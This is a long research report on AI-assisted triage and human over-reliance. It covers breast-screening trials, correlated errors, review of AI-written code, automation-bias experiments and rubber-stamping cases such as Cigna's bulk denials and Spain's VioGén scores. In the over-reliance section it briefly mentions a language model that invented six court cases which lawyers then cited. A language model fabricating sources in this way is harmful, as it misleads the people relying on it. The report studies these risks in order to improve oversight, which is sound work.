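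Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Levari and colleagues found that people became more willing to report a target as targets became rarer. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that the direction of the effect can depend on whether people are told after each case if they were right. Reviewers in a governance office often get no such feedback, and most of these experiments used images rather than documents. An office therefore cannot assume that its reviewers will become too lenient; some may start objecting to harmless proposals when dangerous ones are rare.

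Triage makes targets more common among the flagged cases and rarer among the rest. In the 10,000-case example, the base rate is 2 per cent in the unsorted queue, 15.5 per cent among the flagged cases and about 0.2 per cent among the unflagged ones. If the low-prevalence effect applies, a reviewer will miss a smaller share of the targets in the flagged cases than in an unsorted queue, and a larger share in the unflagged cases. An organisation that samples unflagged cases to estimate the tool's misses should therefore mix them with flagged ones and hide the labels.

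### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on triage comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish breast screening programme (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard double reading or reading with AI support.

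In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Examinations with a score of 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one. The vendor had calibrated the scores so that about a tenth of examinations would fall at each level, although only 7 per cent scored 10. Radiologists could see the score before they started. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to display these marks only after reading the images themselves.

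The researchers intended the scores to influence the radiologists, an effect they called a "beneficial bias". A high score was meant to make radiologists less likely to overlook a cancer, and a low one to make them less likely to recall a healthy woman for more tests.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. The table combines results from the two papers with the interval-cancer counts in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

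| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI support did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, with almost no change in false alarms. The trial also met its goal of showing that AI support was no more than 20 per cent worse than double reading on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. It did not establish that AI support prevents these cancers, because the estimated 12 per cent reduction has a margin of error that runs from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise.

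Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, yet there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining 65 may be cancers that standard screening would have found a round later, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused illness, and treating them would do harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive growths that are most likely to be harmless. But the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*

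The radiologists had instructions to recall every woman whose examination the software put in the highest-risk group, except for obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 39 per cent. Hernström and colleagues credit this willingness to overrule the software with keeping false alarms low. Most of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year and had over five years' experience, so a new reviewer might not have rejected the right warnings.

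MASAI tested triage, labels and image marks together, so its results cannot show how much each contributed. The trial also used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, in a programme that recalls few women. The score determined only whether one or two radiologists read an examination, so the trial did not test leaving the cases that the tool rates as low-risk unread.

AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a study of 31,301 women in Spain, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, in which software excluded about two-thirds of examinations from human reading. The women also had routine readings, which protected them against anything the software missed. An office that stops reading unflagged cases altogether loses that protection.

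The Norwegian researchers estimated that replacing one of the two readers with AI would halve screen-reading but have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because reading is quick and radiologists have many other duties. Roy, Sossavi and Molière, in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, conclude from a meta-analysis that triage consistently halves the workload, whereas using AI as the second reader may just shift people's work to resolving more disagreements.

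A governance office would find it hard to run a similar test. The Swedish researchers could use a cancer registry to count the cancers that screening missed, but no registry lists the tenants who acted on a bad letter. Radiologists also examine the same kind of image thousands of times a year, so the results apply better to reviewing letters or fraud alerts than to reviewing varied proposals for new AI systems.

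### The "normal" label in PRAIM

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the German PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two people read each examination, whatever label the software gave it. The software tagged 57 per cent of examinations as "normal". For another 1.5 per cent it provided a "safety net", a warning that appeared if a radiologist judged the examination unsuspicious and showed where to look again. The remaining examinations had no label.

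The 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used it. After statistical adjustment, the radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, while recalls were about the same.

Much of this difference depends on the adjustment, since the unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. Some radiologists had read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the others, which left the comparison group with a higher share of suspicious cases. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for who had read each examination and whether the software had tagged it "normal", and several further checks gave similar results. But because radiologists chose which program to use, PRAIM is still weaker evidence than a randomised trial.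 Some of its authors also work for Vara, which makes the software.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged "normal", 30 seconds on one without a label and 99 seconds on one with a safety net. The "normal" tag may have made them hurry, but images with nothing suspicious are also easier to read. The researchers could not measure reading times without AI, so they could not separate the two explanations.

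The study's counts allow a rough test of whether the label caused misses. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged "normal", or 13 per 100,000. The software also classified the comparison group's examinations, generally without showing readers the result. Those readers found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations classified as normal, or 23 per 100,000. The lower rate in the AI group is consistent with the label making readers less careful. However, the numbers are small, the groups were not randomized, and readers in the AI group recalled a slightly larger share of these women (1.2 against 1.1 per cent), which suggests that they were not just clearing them automatically.

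Even if the label explained the whole gap, it would account for about 16 missed cancers, whereas radiologists found 204 after changing their minds in response to a safety-net warning. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these 204, though the second reader might have caught some of them. Radiologists saw the warning only after they had reached a view, which may have made them less likely to accept whatever the software suggested.

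### When people and tools miss the same cases

If a tool misses 10 per cent of harmful cases and its reviewer misses 20 per cent, 2 per cent will escape both only if their errors are independent. In practice, the same cases are often hard for both, so the share that escapes is probably higher.

Suppose the reviewer in the 10,000-case example could spend 20 minutes on every case and would then catch 160 of the 200 harmful ones. If the reviewer's errors were independent of the tool's, the 160 would be 144 of the 180 harmful cases that the tool flagged and 16 of the 20 that it missed. But the cases the tool missed are probably subtle, so suppose instead that the reviewer would catch only 6 of them and, with the total still at 160, 154 of the flagged ones.

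| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases stopped by reading only the flagged cases | 144 | 154 |
| Extra harmful cases stopped by also reading the unflagged cases | 16 | 6 |
| Harmful cases that both reviewer and tool miss | 4 | 14 |

Correlation improves triage in this example, because the tool discards cases that the reviewer would mostly have missed anyway. But correlation also makes a second check much less useful. Reading the 8,840 unflagged cases takes 2,947 hours and stops 6 harmful cases, instead of the 16 it would stop if the errors were independent. An organisation that assumes independence will also believe that 4 harmful cases escape both checks, when 14 do.

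Software and reviewers can make the same errors because the evidence is faint or absent. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening images of 119 women who later developed interval cancers, and in 69 per cent of cases saw no sign of cancer even in hindsight.

Training can also lead a tool to make the same mistakes as reviewers. Developers often train a tool on examples that people have labelled, so it may learn to overlook what those people overlooked. Vara's developers used radiologists' reports and markings, but they also used biopsy results and later screenings, which can correct some of the readers' mistakes. The tool's labels can lead to more shared mistakes when a reviewer passes a case because the tool did.

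AI tools can find some, but not all, of the cancers that radiologists miss. Eisemann and colleagues cite evidence that AI detects 20 to 40 per cent of the interval cancers that radiologists missed but could see or suspect in retrospect. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a study of three-dimensional mammograms, found that a tool correctly located 35 per cent of 46 interval cancers and marked the wrong place in another 24 per cent. A buyer should therefore not expect a tool's overall hit rate to apply to the cancers that people miss.

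### Sorting AI-written code

In software development, people often do the triage themselves. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, which someone else reviews before the change becomes part of the program. AI agents can now write pull requests with little human effort, but people still have to check them. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about how they decide which AI-written requests are worth reviewing.

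Respondents wanted a request to make a limited change, give a reason that fitted the project, and show testing beyond the automatic checks. They also wanted a contributor who would answer questions and someone who would take responsibility for the code afterwards. They did not reject a request merely because AI had written it, but reviewers might postpone one that lacked these things, pass it to someone else or examine it more sceptically. Rahman and colleagues call the work that then falls on the reviewer "reviewability debt".

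This way of sorting estimates how much work a review will take, whereas the flagging tool and the mammography software estimate how likely a case is to be harmful. A change that is easy to review because it is well explained may still contain a serious security hole, and a valuable repair may wait because its author explained it badly. AI can also write a polished description and a set of tests, so these no longer show that a person has understood the code.

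Other research that Rahman and colleagues cite suggests that the burden is real but uneven. Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. Afroz and colleagues studied 294 projects and found that the acceptance rate for one-time contributors was 18 per cent lower than they estimated it would otherwise have been. Newcomers who write careful code may therefore be rejected more often because others submit so much careless code.

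Some projects now set conditions for entering the queue. Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Of these policies, 78 per cent allowed contributors to use AI, 51 per cent required them to disclose it, and 74 per cent required human involvement. The survey cannot show whether such conditions select better code, because it records only what reviewers say they do and how they respond to imagined cases.

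Reviewing proposals is more like reviewing code than reading mammograms, because proposals vary widely and their quality depends partly on who submits them. A product team can use AI to fill in a risk questionnaire, just as a programmer can use it to describe a change, so fluent answers are little evidence that the team has considered who might be harmed. Before starting a full review, the office could ask the proposal's owner to explain the main risks in conversation and name the person who will deal with them after launch.

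## Over-reliance: accepting a tool's wrong answer

A reviewer who does see a harmful case may still let it through because the tool rated it safe. Over-reliance means accepting a tool's output when the available evidence gave reason to check or reject it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. The lawyers could have discovered the problem by looking up any of the six. The opposite failure, under-reliance, is rejecting or ignoring the tool's output when following it would have been better.

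### Behaviour, attitude and tendency

Over-reliance is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on a tool because one expects it to work well. An official who distrusts a scoring tool may still accept its scores because he has 90 applications to finish by Friday. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) therefore warn against using trust questionnaires to measure whether people rely on a tool appropriately.

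Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated recommendation more weight than its reliability warrants. It is one possible cause of over-reliance, but a single accepted error is not enough to establish automation bias. Complacency is reduced monitoring, as when a reviewer stops opening the tenant's file because the drafts are usually fine. Anchoring occurs when the first figure a person sees pulls their later judgement towards it, whether or not the figure came from a machine. A hiring manager who sees a score of 35, watches the recording and gives the applicant 45, but would have given 60 without seeing the score, has rejected the tool's score but still shows anchoring.

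Over-reliance can lead to two kinds of error. A reviewer makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong recommendation, such as blocking a sound letter because the tool flagged it. A reviewer makes an error of omission by failing to act because the tool gave no warning.

Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of omission, in which ten readers from the British breast screening service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the AI. Their eye movements also changed, which suggests that the missing prompt affected where they looked as well as how they judged what they saw. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test set.

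### When the tool is better than the reviewer

Suppose a reviewer working alone would decide 70 per cent of cases correctly, and the tool decides 90 per cent correctly. Over 1,000 cases, she would make 300 mistakes by following her own judgement throughout and 100 by accepting all the tool's answers, though each of those 100 wrong acceptances could be called over-reliance.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) discusses a more extreme case, in which the person is right 60 per cent of the time and the tool 99.999 per cent. A person who is unsure of the answer should accept the tool's, and that decision is still a good one even if the answer turns out to be the tool's one mistake in 100,000. The paper also imagines two identical loan applications that a tool recommends approving. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by results, accepting the tool's recommendation was appropriate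 for the borrower who repaid and over-reliance for the one who defaulted, although nobody could have told the applications apart.

The paper calls this way of judging "outcome-graded". It favors a "strategy-graded" standard, under which a reviewer should accept the tool's answer when the tool can be expected to do better than she would. That expectation depends on the information she uses. If she considers only past accuracy, she will always defer to the tool and never catch an error. To catch errors, she needs evidence from the case at hand.

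Suppose 50 of her 1,000 cases carry a visible warning that the tool was working from a bad transcript. The tool is right in 20 of these, and she would be right in 35. Accepting all 50 without looking is over-reliance, even in the 20 cases where the tool is right. Deciding these 50 herself would raise the number of correct decisions from 900 to 915. The tool's other 70 mistakes came without any sign of trouble, so accepting them was not over-reliance.

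The available evidence must include what a reasonable check would have revealed. Otherwise, a reviewer who never opened the file would not count as over-relying, because she saw nothing that contradicted the tool. How much checking is reasonable depends on the stakes and the time available. The lawyers could have looked up six cases before filing, but a reviewer with three minutes per letter cannot reread a tenant's whole history.

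The 70 undetectable mistakes still harm people, so an organisation should count them when it measures the harm its system does. To prevent them, it needs a better tool, more information in the file or a different kind of check, because telling the reviewer to be more careful will not help with mistakes the reviewer cannot detect.

### The dispute over measurement

Most experiments classify reliance by whether the answers were right, regardless of what participants could have known. Raees and Papangelis found three ways of doing this across 22 studies. Ten studies used what they call the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. The table shows how each view classifies the same sequences of answers.

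| First answer | Tool's answer | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |

Researchers have traditionally counted every accepted error as over-reliance, even if the person would have made the same mistake alone. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors in breast imaging, for example, recorded automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matched the AI's wrong answer. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) objects that researchers cannot separate the tool's influence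 from mistakes that would have happened anyway unless they know how people perform unaided.

The appropriateness view avoids this problem by asking people for an answer before they see the tool's. It counts only the cases where the two differ, and produces two ratios:

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ (right answers kept + right answers abandoned), when the tool is wrong

relative AI reliance = wrong answers corrected ÷ (wrong answers corrected + wrong answers kept), when the tool is right

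Suppose a tool gives the wrong answer in 100 yes-or-no cases, and the reviewer's final answer is wrong in 60 of them. By the traditional measure, over-reliance is 60 per cent. But if her first answer was already wrong in 45 cases, she switched from a right answer to the tool's wrong one in only 15. She kept 40 of her 55 right answers, so her relative self-reliance is 73 per cent.

Asking for a first answer, as 20 of the 22 studies did, makes people think about the case before they see any advice, and that may change how they use it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, note that in most real applications the recommendation comes first. The appropriateness view is also still based on results, so someone who drops a correct guess because a tool that is 99.999 per cent accurate disagrees counts as over-relying.

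### Accepting too often, or accepting the wrong answers

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, come closer to asking what a person could have known. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the tool's answer when it differs from the person's own:

reliance level = Pr(final answer = tool's answer | tool's answer ≠ person's own answer)

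They compare this level with that of an ideal decision-maker, who sees the same case and the same two answers and knows how likely each answer is to be right. A person above the ideal level over-relies, and a person below it under-relies.

A person can follow a tool as often as an ideal decision-maker would and still perform badly. Suppose a reviewer and a tool disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, the tool is right in 80, and clues in the files would reveal which 80. The ideal decision-maker follows the tool in those 80 and gets all 100 right. The reviewer also follows it in 80 cases, but she ignores the clues and picks the cases at random. She can expect to be right in 64 of the 80 cases where she follows the tool and 4 of the 20 where she does not, for a total of 68, compared with 80 if she had always followed the tool.

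Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss and distinguish it from the loss caused by following the tool too often or too rarely. By their definition, the reviewer does not over-rely, because she follows the tool at the right overall rate. But she accepted 16 wrong answers despite visible clues, which is over-reliance in the case-by-case sense used for the lawyers.

In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, online participants answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers improved scores when the AI was right and lowered them when it was wrong, so the researchers suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants did follow the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but that this lowered their scores only slightly. Following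 it on the wrong questions lowered their scores far more, so telling them to trust the AI less would have left most of the problem in place.

In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was so much better than they were that they would have scored higher by always accepting its answer. Many of the AI errors they accepted therefore resulted from a sensible policy of deferring to it.

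The ideal in these reanalyses is hard to estimate. The main method assumes a perfect reader could have known the right answer in each case, so it may overstate the ideal. Guo and colleagues report that a more conservative estimate supported the same conclusions. Admission test questions also differ from a letter that a reviewer must compare with a tenant's file, because each question has one right answer and contains everything needed to find it.

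### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, carried out the best-known experiment in medicine. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

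| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The middle column shows the radiologists' accuracy with a correct suggestion, not their unaided accuracy, as the account in Inside Precision Medicine makes clear. The gap between the columns therefore includes both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones, so the harm alone may be smaller than the gap.

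Whether the radiologists over-relied depends partly on their skill. The very experienced group rated almost half of the wrongly labelled mammograms correctly, so at least some of the images showed enough for an expert to reject the suggestion. A beginner who could not see that evidence, and had just watched the product get ten out of ten right, had better reason to defer.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* isolates the effect of bad advice better, because its nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

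The most experienced readers in the aneurysm study accepted no false findings, but those in the mammography experiment accepted many wrong suggestions. With only 30 ratings per group, the aneurysm study is too small to show that experience protects people from over-reliance. An organisation should not assume that its senior staff will always catch a tool's mistakes.

### Physicians with training in AI

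A physician who consults a language model must judge a written argument, whereas a radiologist compares a suggestion with an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary medical resources. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and the other half received the model's unaltered recommendations.

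Three physicians scored the quality of the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9 per cent in the group that received unaltered advice and 73.3 per cent in the group whose advice contained errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a margin of error spanning about 8 to 20 points. The participating physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent in the group that received errors.

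These averages cover all six cases, including the three with unaltered advice. If the errors did damage only in the cases where they appeared, the loss in those cases was about twice as large, or 28 points. The physicians had other resources and about 12 minutes per case, so they could do some checking. However, both groups received advice, so the trial did not measure how the physicians would have done without any. Some of the gap may come from the first group's good advice on the three altered cases.

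Training did not prevent the harm in the trial. Sánchez points out that this does not show training is useless, because all the physicians had been trained.

Wrong advice from people can have much the same effect. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians the same incorrect advice but told some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. According to Sánchez, the advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both groups. The experiment was a short online task with only eight cases. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about calling every accepted AI error automation bias, since people may find it hard to reject advice when they are unsure.

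### Physicians and contrary evidence

In the experiments on images and written cases, each case contained evidence that the tool was wrong. Vinas and colleagues tested whether physicians would learn that a tool was wrong from results across many cases. They ran two online experiments about an invented disease and an experimental drug, and analysed the answers of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients, of whom an AI had labelled 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and learned immediately whether the patient recovered. Both groups responded identically, so the labels were uninformative.

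In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 per cent of treated patients and 20 per cent of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without the drug. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | Drug that works: "highly sensitive" | Drug that works: "less sensitive" | Useless drug: "highly sensitive" | Useless drug: "less sensitive" |
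|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

With the drug that worked, an average physician treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients, of whom 19 would have recovered, and about 17 "less sensitive" patients, of whom 12 would have recovered. The proportion is the same, yet physicians rated the drug much higher for the "highly sensitive" group. They also left about 13 "less sensitive" patients untreated, which meant roughly 7 fewer recoveries per physician.

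Physicians thought the useless drug worked, but the labels explain only part of that overestimate, the gap of about 20 points between the two groups. People often credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway, even without AI.

In the first experiment, physicians who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels noticeably more, and neither did those with a more favourable view of AI in general. This fits the distinction between trust and reliance, although self-reports may miss attitudes that people do not recognise in themselves.

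Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate bias from reasonable deference. The physicians had learned to work within established classifications, knew nothing about this disease, and weren't told whether the AI had passed any tests. Deferring was sensible at first but harder to justify after 60 results, particularly when the question was how well the drug worked. Still, some physicians may have thought that a few dozen patients were too few to overturn a classification they assumed to be sound.

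Earlier experiments by the same researchers found the same pattern among ordinary internet users, even though the instructions did not explicitly say that the labels came from an AI. The label itself may therefore matter more than its source. This is a concern for any office that puts "low risk" at the top of a file, whether the label comes from a model or a colleague.

### Why people accept wrong answers

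The explanation with the most experimental support is that people over-rely on a tool to save effort, since checking an answer takes more time and thought than accepting it. Raees and Papangelis report that people over-rely less when a correct answer is worth much more to them, for instance when a mistake could mean sending an unprofessional email to their boss. People over-rely more when a task is complex and they lack expertise in it.

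Fluent text is a plausible cause of over-reliance, but there is little evidence for it. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that readers mistake polish for reliability because a language model's fabrications are worded as confidently as its facts. Sánchez found no study that tested this directly, and *Large language models in emergency medicine education* attributes the warning to opinion pieces and surveys. Qazi and colleagues gave both groups fluent advice, so their trial cannot show whether fluency has an effect. A direct test would give some reviewers wrong advice in confident prose and others the same advice in rough notes.

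People might also stop questioning a tool if it works well at first. Dratsch and colleagues showed every radiologist ten correct suggestions first, so they could not measure this effect. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes an experiment that varied the order in which physicians saw correct and incorrect suggestions. The order did not affect how readily they accepted later suggestions.

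The main experiments also did not isolate the effect of time pressure, though it seems an obvious cause of over-reliance. Qazi and colleagues gave everyone the same 75 minutes. Checking takes time, so an organisation that cuts review time has good reason to expect more accepted errors, but these trials do not show how many more.

Fogliato and colleagues tested anchoring more directly by asking participants to estimate the risk that a defendant would be arrested again. Some participants saw the AI's estimate from the start, while others gave their own first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues think this conclusion should be re-examined because the best achievable scores differed between the groups.

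### From experiments to a review office

The experiments show that wrong advice can mislead people, including experts, but not how often it does so at work. Dratsch and colleagues made 30 per cent of the suggestions in their main set wrong, and Qazi and colleagues put errors into half of one group's cases. If a deployed tool is wrong in 1 per cent of cases and reviewers accept 80 per cent of its errors, they accept a wrong answer in 8 of every 1,000 cases. With a 30 per cent error rate and the same acceptance rate, they accept a wrong answer in 240 of every 1,000.

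Reviewers at work would probably accept a different share of wrong answers than participants in the experiments do, however. Frequent errors may make participants more careful, in which case reviewers at work, who see fewer errors, would accept a larger share of them. But participants in a simulation risk no harm to a patient or to their own careers, so they may check less than they would in their jobs. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

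The participants and tools also do not closely resemble those in an office. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and 7 of the studies used a simulated AI. Most of the studies measured reliance at fixed points, not how it developed over time.

Proposal review has no known right answer against which to count accepted errors, but one can still ask what the reviewer could have known. If a proposal has a "low risk" label but its description mentions advice on evictions, a reviewer who approves it because of the label is over-relying on the label, even if the system never harms a tenant.

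## Rubber-stamping: approval without examination

Rubber-stamping means approving cases without examining them in a way that could have changed the decision. Reviewers who do this pass a tool's errors because they never look at the case. The physicians in the Pakistani trial, by contrast, had about 12 minutes for each case, and wrong advice still misled some of them.

Suppose two reviewers in a housing office approve the same harmful letter. One opens the tenant's file, compares the dates and wrongly concludes that the letter is correct. The other clicks "approve" without opening anything. Clearer evidence in the file might have helped the first reviewer, but not the second. If a reasonable check would have exposed the error, the second reviewer was also over-relying on the tool. But someone who approves 500 letters unread has rubber-stamped all of them, even if every letter is sound. A reviewer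 who reads every letter closely but has no power to stop one is also rubber-stamping.

### What an agreement rate can show

Reviewers should agree with a good tool almost all the time, so a high rate of agreement is not enough to show that they are rubber-stamping. If a tool decides 10,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong, a reviewer who judges every case correctly will agree with it 99% of the time.

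| How the reviewer works | Agreement with the tool | Tool's errors corrected | Right answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines every case and always judges correctly | 99% | 100 | 0 |
| Examines every case but is misled by half the errors | 99.5% | 50 | 0 |
| Opens nothing and approves everything | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Opens nothing and rejects one case in 100 at random | 99% | 1 | 99 |

Agreement is more informative when the organisation also knows how accurate the tool is. If reviewers agree with it in a share A of cases and it is right in a share p, they have accepted a wrong answer in at least A − p of all cases. Reviewers who agree 99 per cent of the time with a tool that is right 80 per cent of the time are therefore accepting at least 19 wrong answers in every 100 cases. Even this calculation cannot reveal whether they looked. Four other kinds of evidence can help:

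- **Time per case.** A manager can compare the time spent with the shortest time in which anyone could do the examination. Speed alone proves little, since the radiologists in the German PRAIM study read "normal" examinations quickly but still recalled some of the women.
- **Records opened.** A reviewer who never opened the tenant's file cannot have compared the letter with it, though opening a file does not prove that anyone read it.
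- **Reasons written.** Reasons that mention facts of the case suggest an examination, while the same sentence in hundreds of files suggests none. Reviewers can also paste in a reason or have software write it.
- **Detection of known errors.** The organisation puts cases with known errors into the queue and counts how many the reviewers catch. A missed error is better evidence of not looking if anyone who looked would have seen it.

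### Cigna's bulk denials

In early 2022, doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, refused more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records that ProPublica examined with The Capitol Forum. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

Cigna's PXDX software checked each claim against a list of the tests and treatments that the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If the test or treatment was not on the list, the software marked the claim for denial and a doctor signed off on it in a batch. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records.

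One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months, or about 3,000 per working day. Spending seven hours a day on nothing else, the director would have had about 8 seconds for each claim.

The records list denials, so they do not show how often doctors overruled the software. But Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, confirmed that no doctor or nurse reviewed the PXDX claims. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, that it was "incorrect" to say doctors rejected claims without examining them, and that nobody lost care because the reviews took place after treatment. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Two members later sued, and Cigna responded that it uses technology to verify coding, according to The Hospitalist.

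Cigna is the clearest field case, because the review times, the unopened records and Muney's own account all point to rubber-stamping. This evidence does not show how many denials were wrong. ProPublica later reported, citing a congressional letter, that about 80 per cent of appeals succeeded against another kind of denial, the refusal to authorise a procedure in advance. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials may be much lower.

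### Spanish police and the VioGén score

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man reported for violence against his partner or former partner will attack her again. An officer marks 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme", which determines how much protection the woman receives. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, reports that officers may raise the level but cannot lower it.

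Officers left the level unchanged in 95 per cent of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) and Eticas both trace this figure to a 2014 study, five years before the police adopted the version of the form that Eticas audited. Officials still gave a figure of about 95 per cent a decade later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a republished New York Times investigation.

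Unlike Cigna's doctors, the officer who fills in the form has dealt with the evidence before seeing the score. The 95 per cent agreement rate comes with no record of how long officers spend considering the score. The rules also inflate that rate, because an officer who thinks the level is too high cannot lower it, and the case counts as agreement. An officer who expects the level to be wrong might instead change an answer on the form, which would not count as an override either. Raising a level also uses scarce police protection, since the system's designers set the thresholds partly to match police resources.

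Eticas interprets the 95 per cent as a sign that officers leave the decision to the system, and cites research suggesting that they relied on it more when the pandemic increased their workload. Officials reply that they train police to overrule the score when the evidence calls for it. Juan José López-Ossorio, the psychologist who has long been in charge of VioGén, told ABC News that officers who have used the tool a lot tend to trust it, and that it reduces bias in their judgement.

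It is reasonable to suspect that officers rubber-stamp VioGén's scores, but nobody has shown that they do, and the number of women killed after low scores does not settle the question. The Star reports that in a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk. But those two levels covered about 87 per cent of active cases in 2021, so some women with low scores would probably be killed even if officers considered every score carefully.

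### Polish job centres

In 2014, Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, each with access to different help. It put about a third of them in profile III, where job centres offered little in practice. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that these people had no right of appeal.

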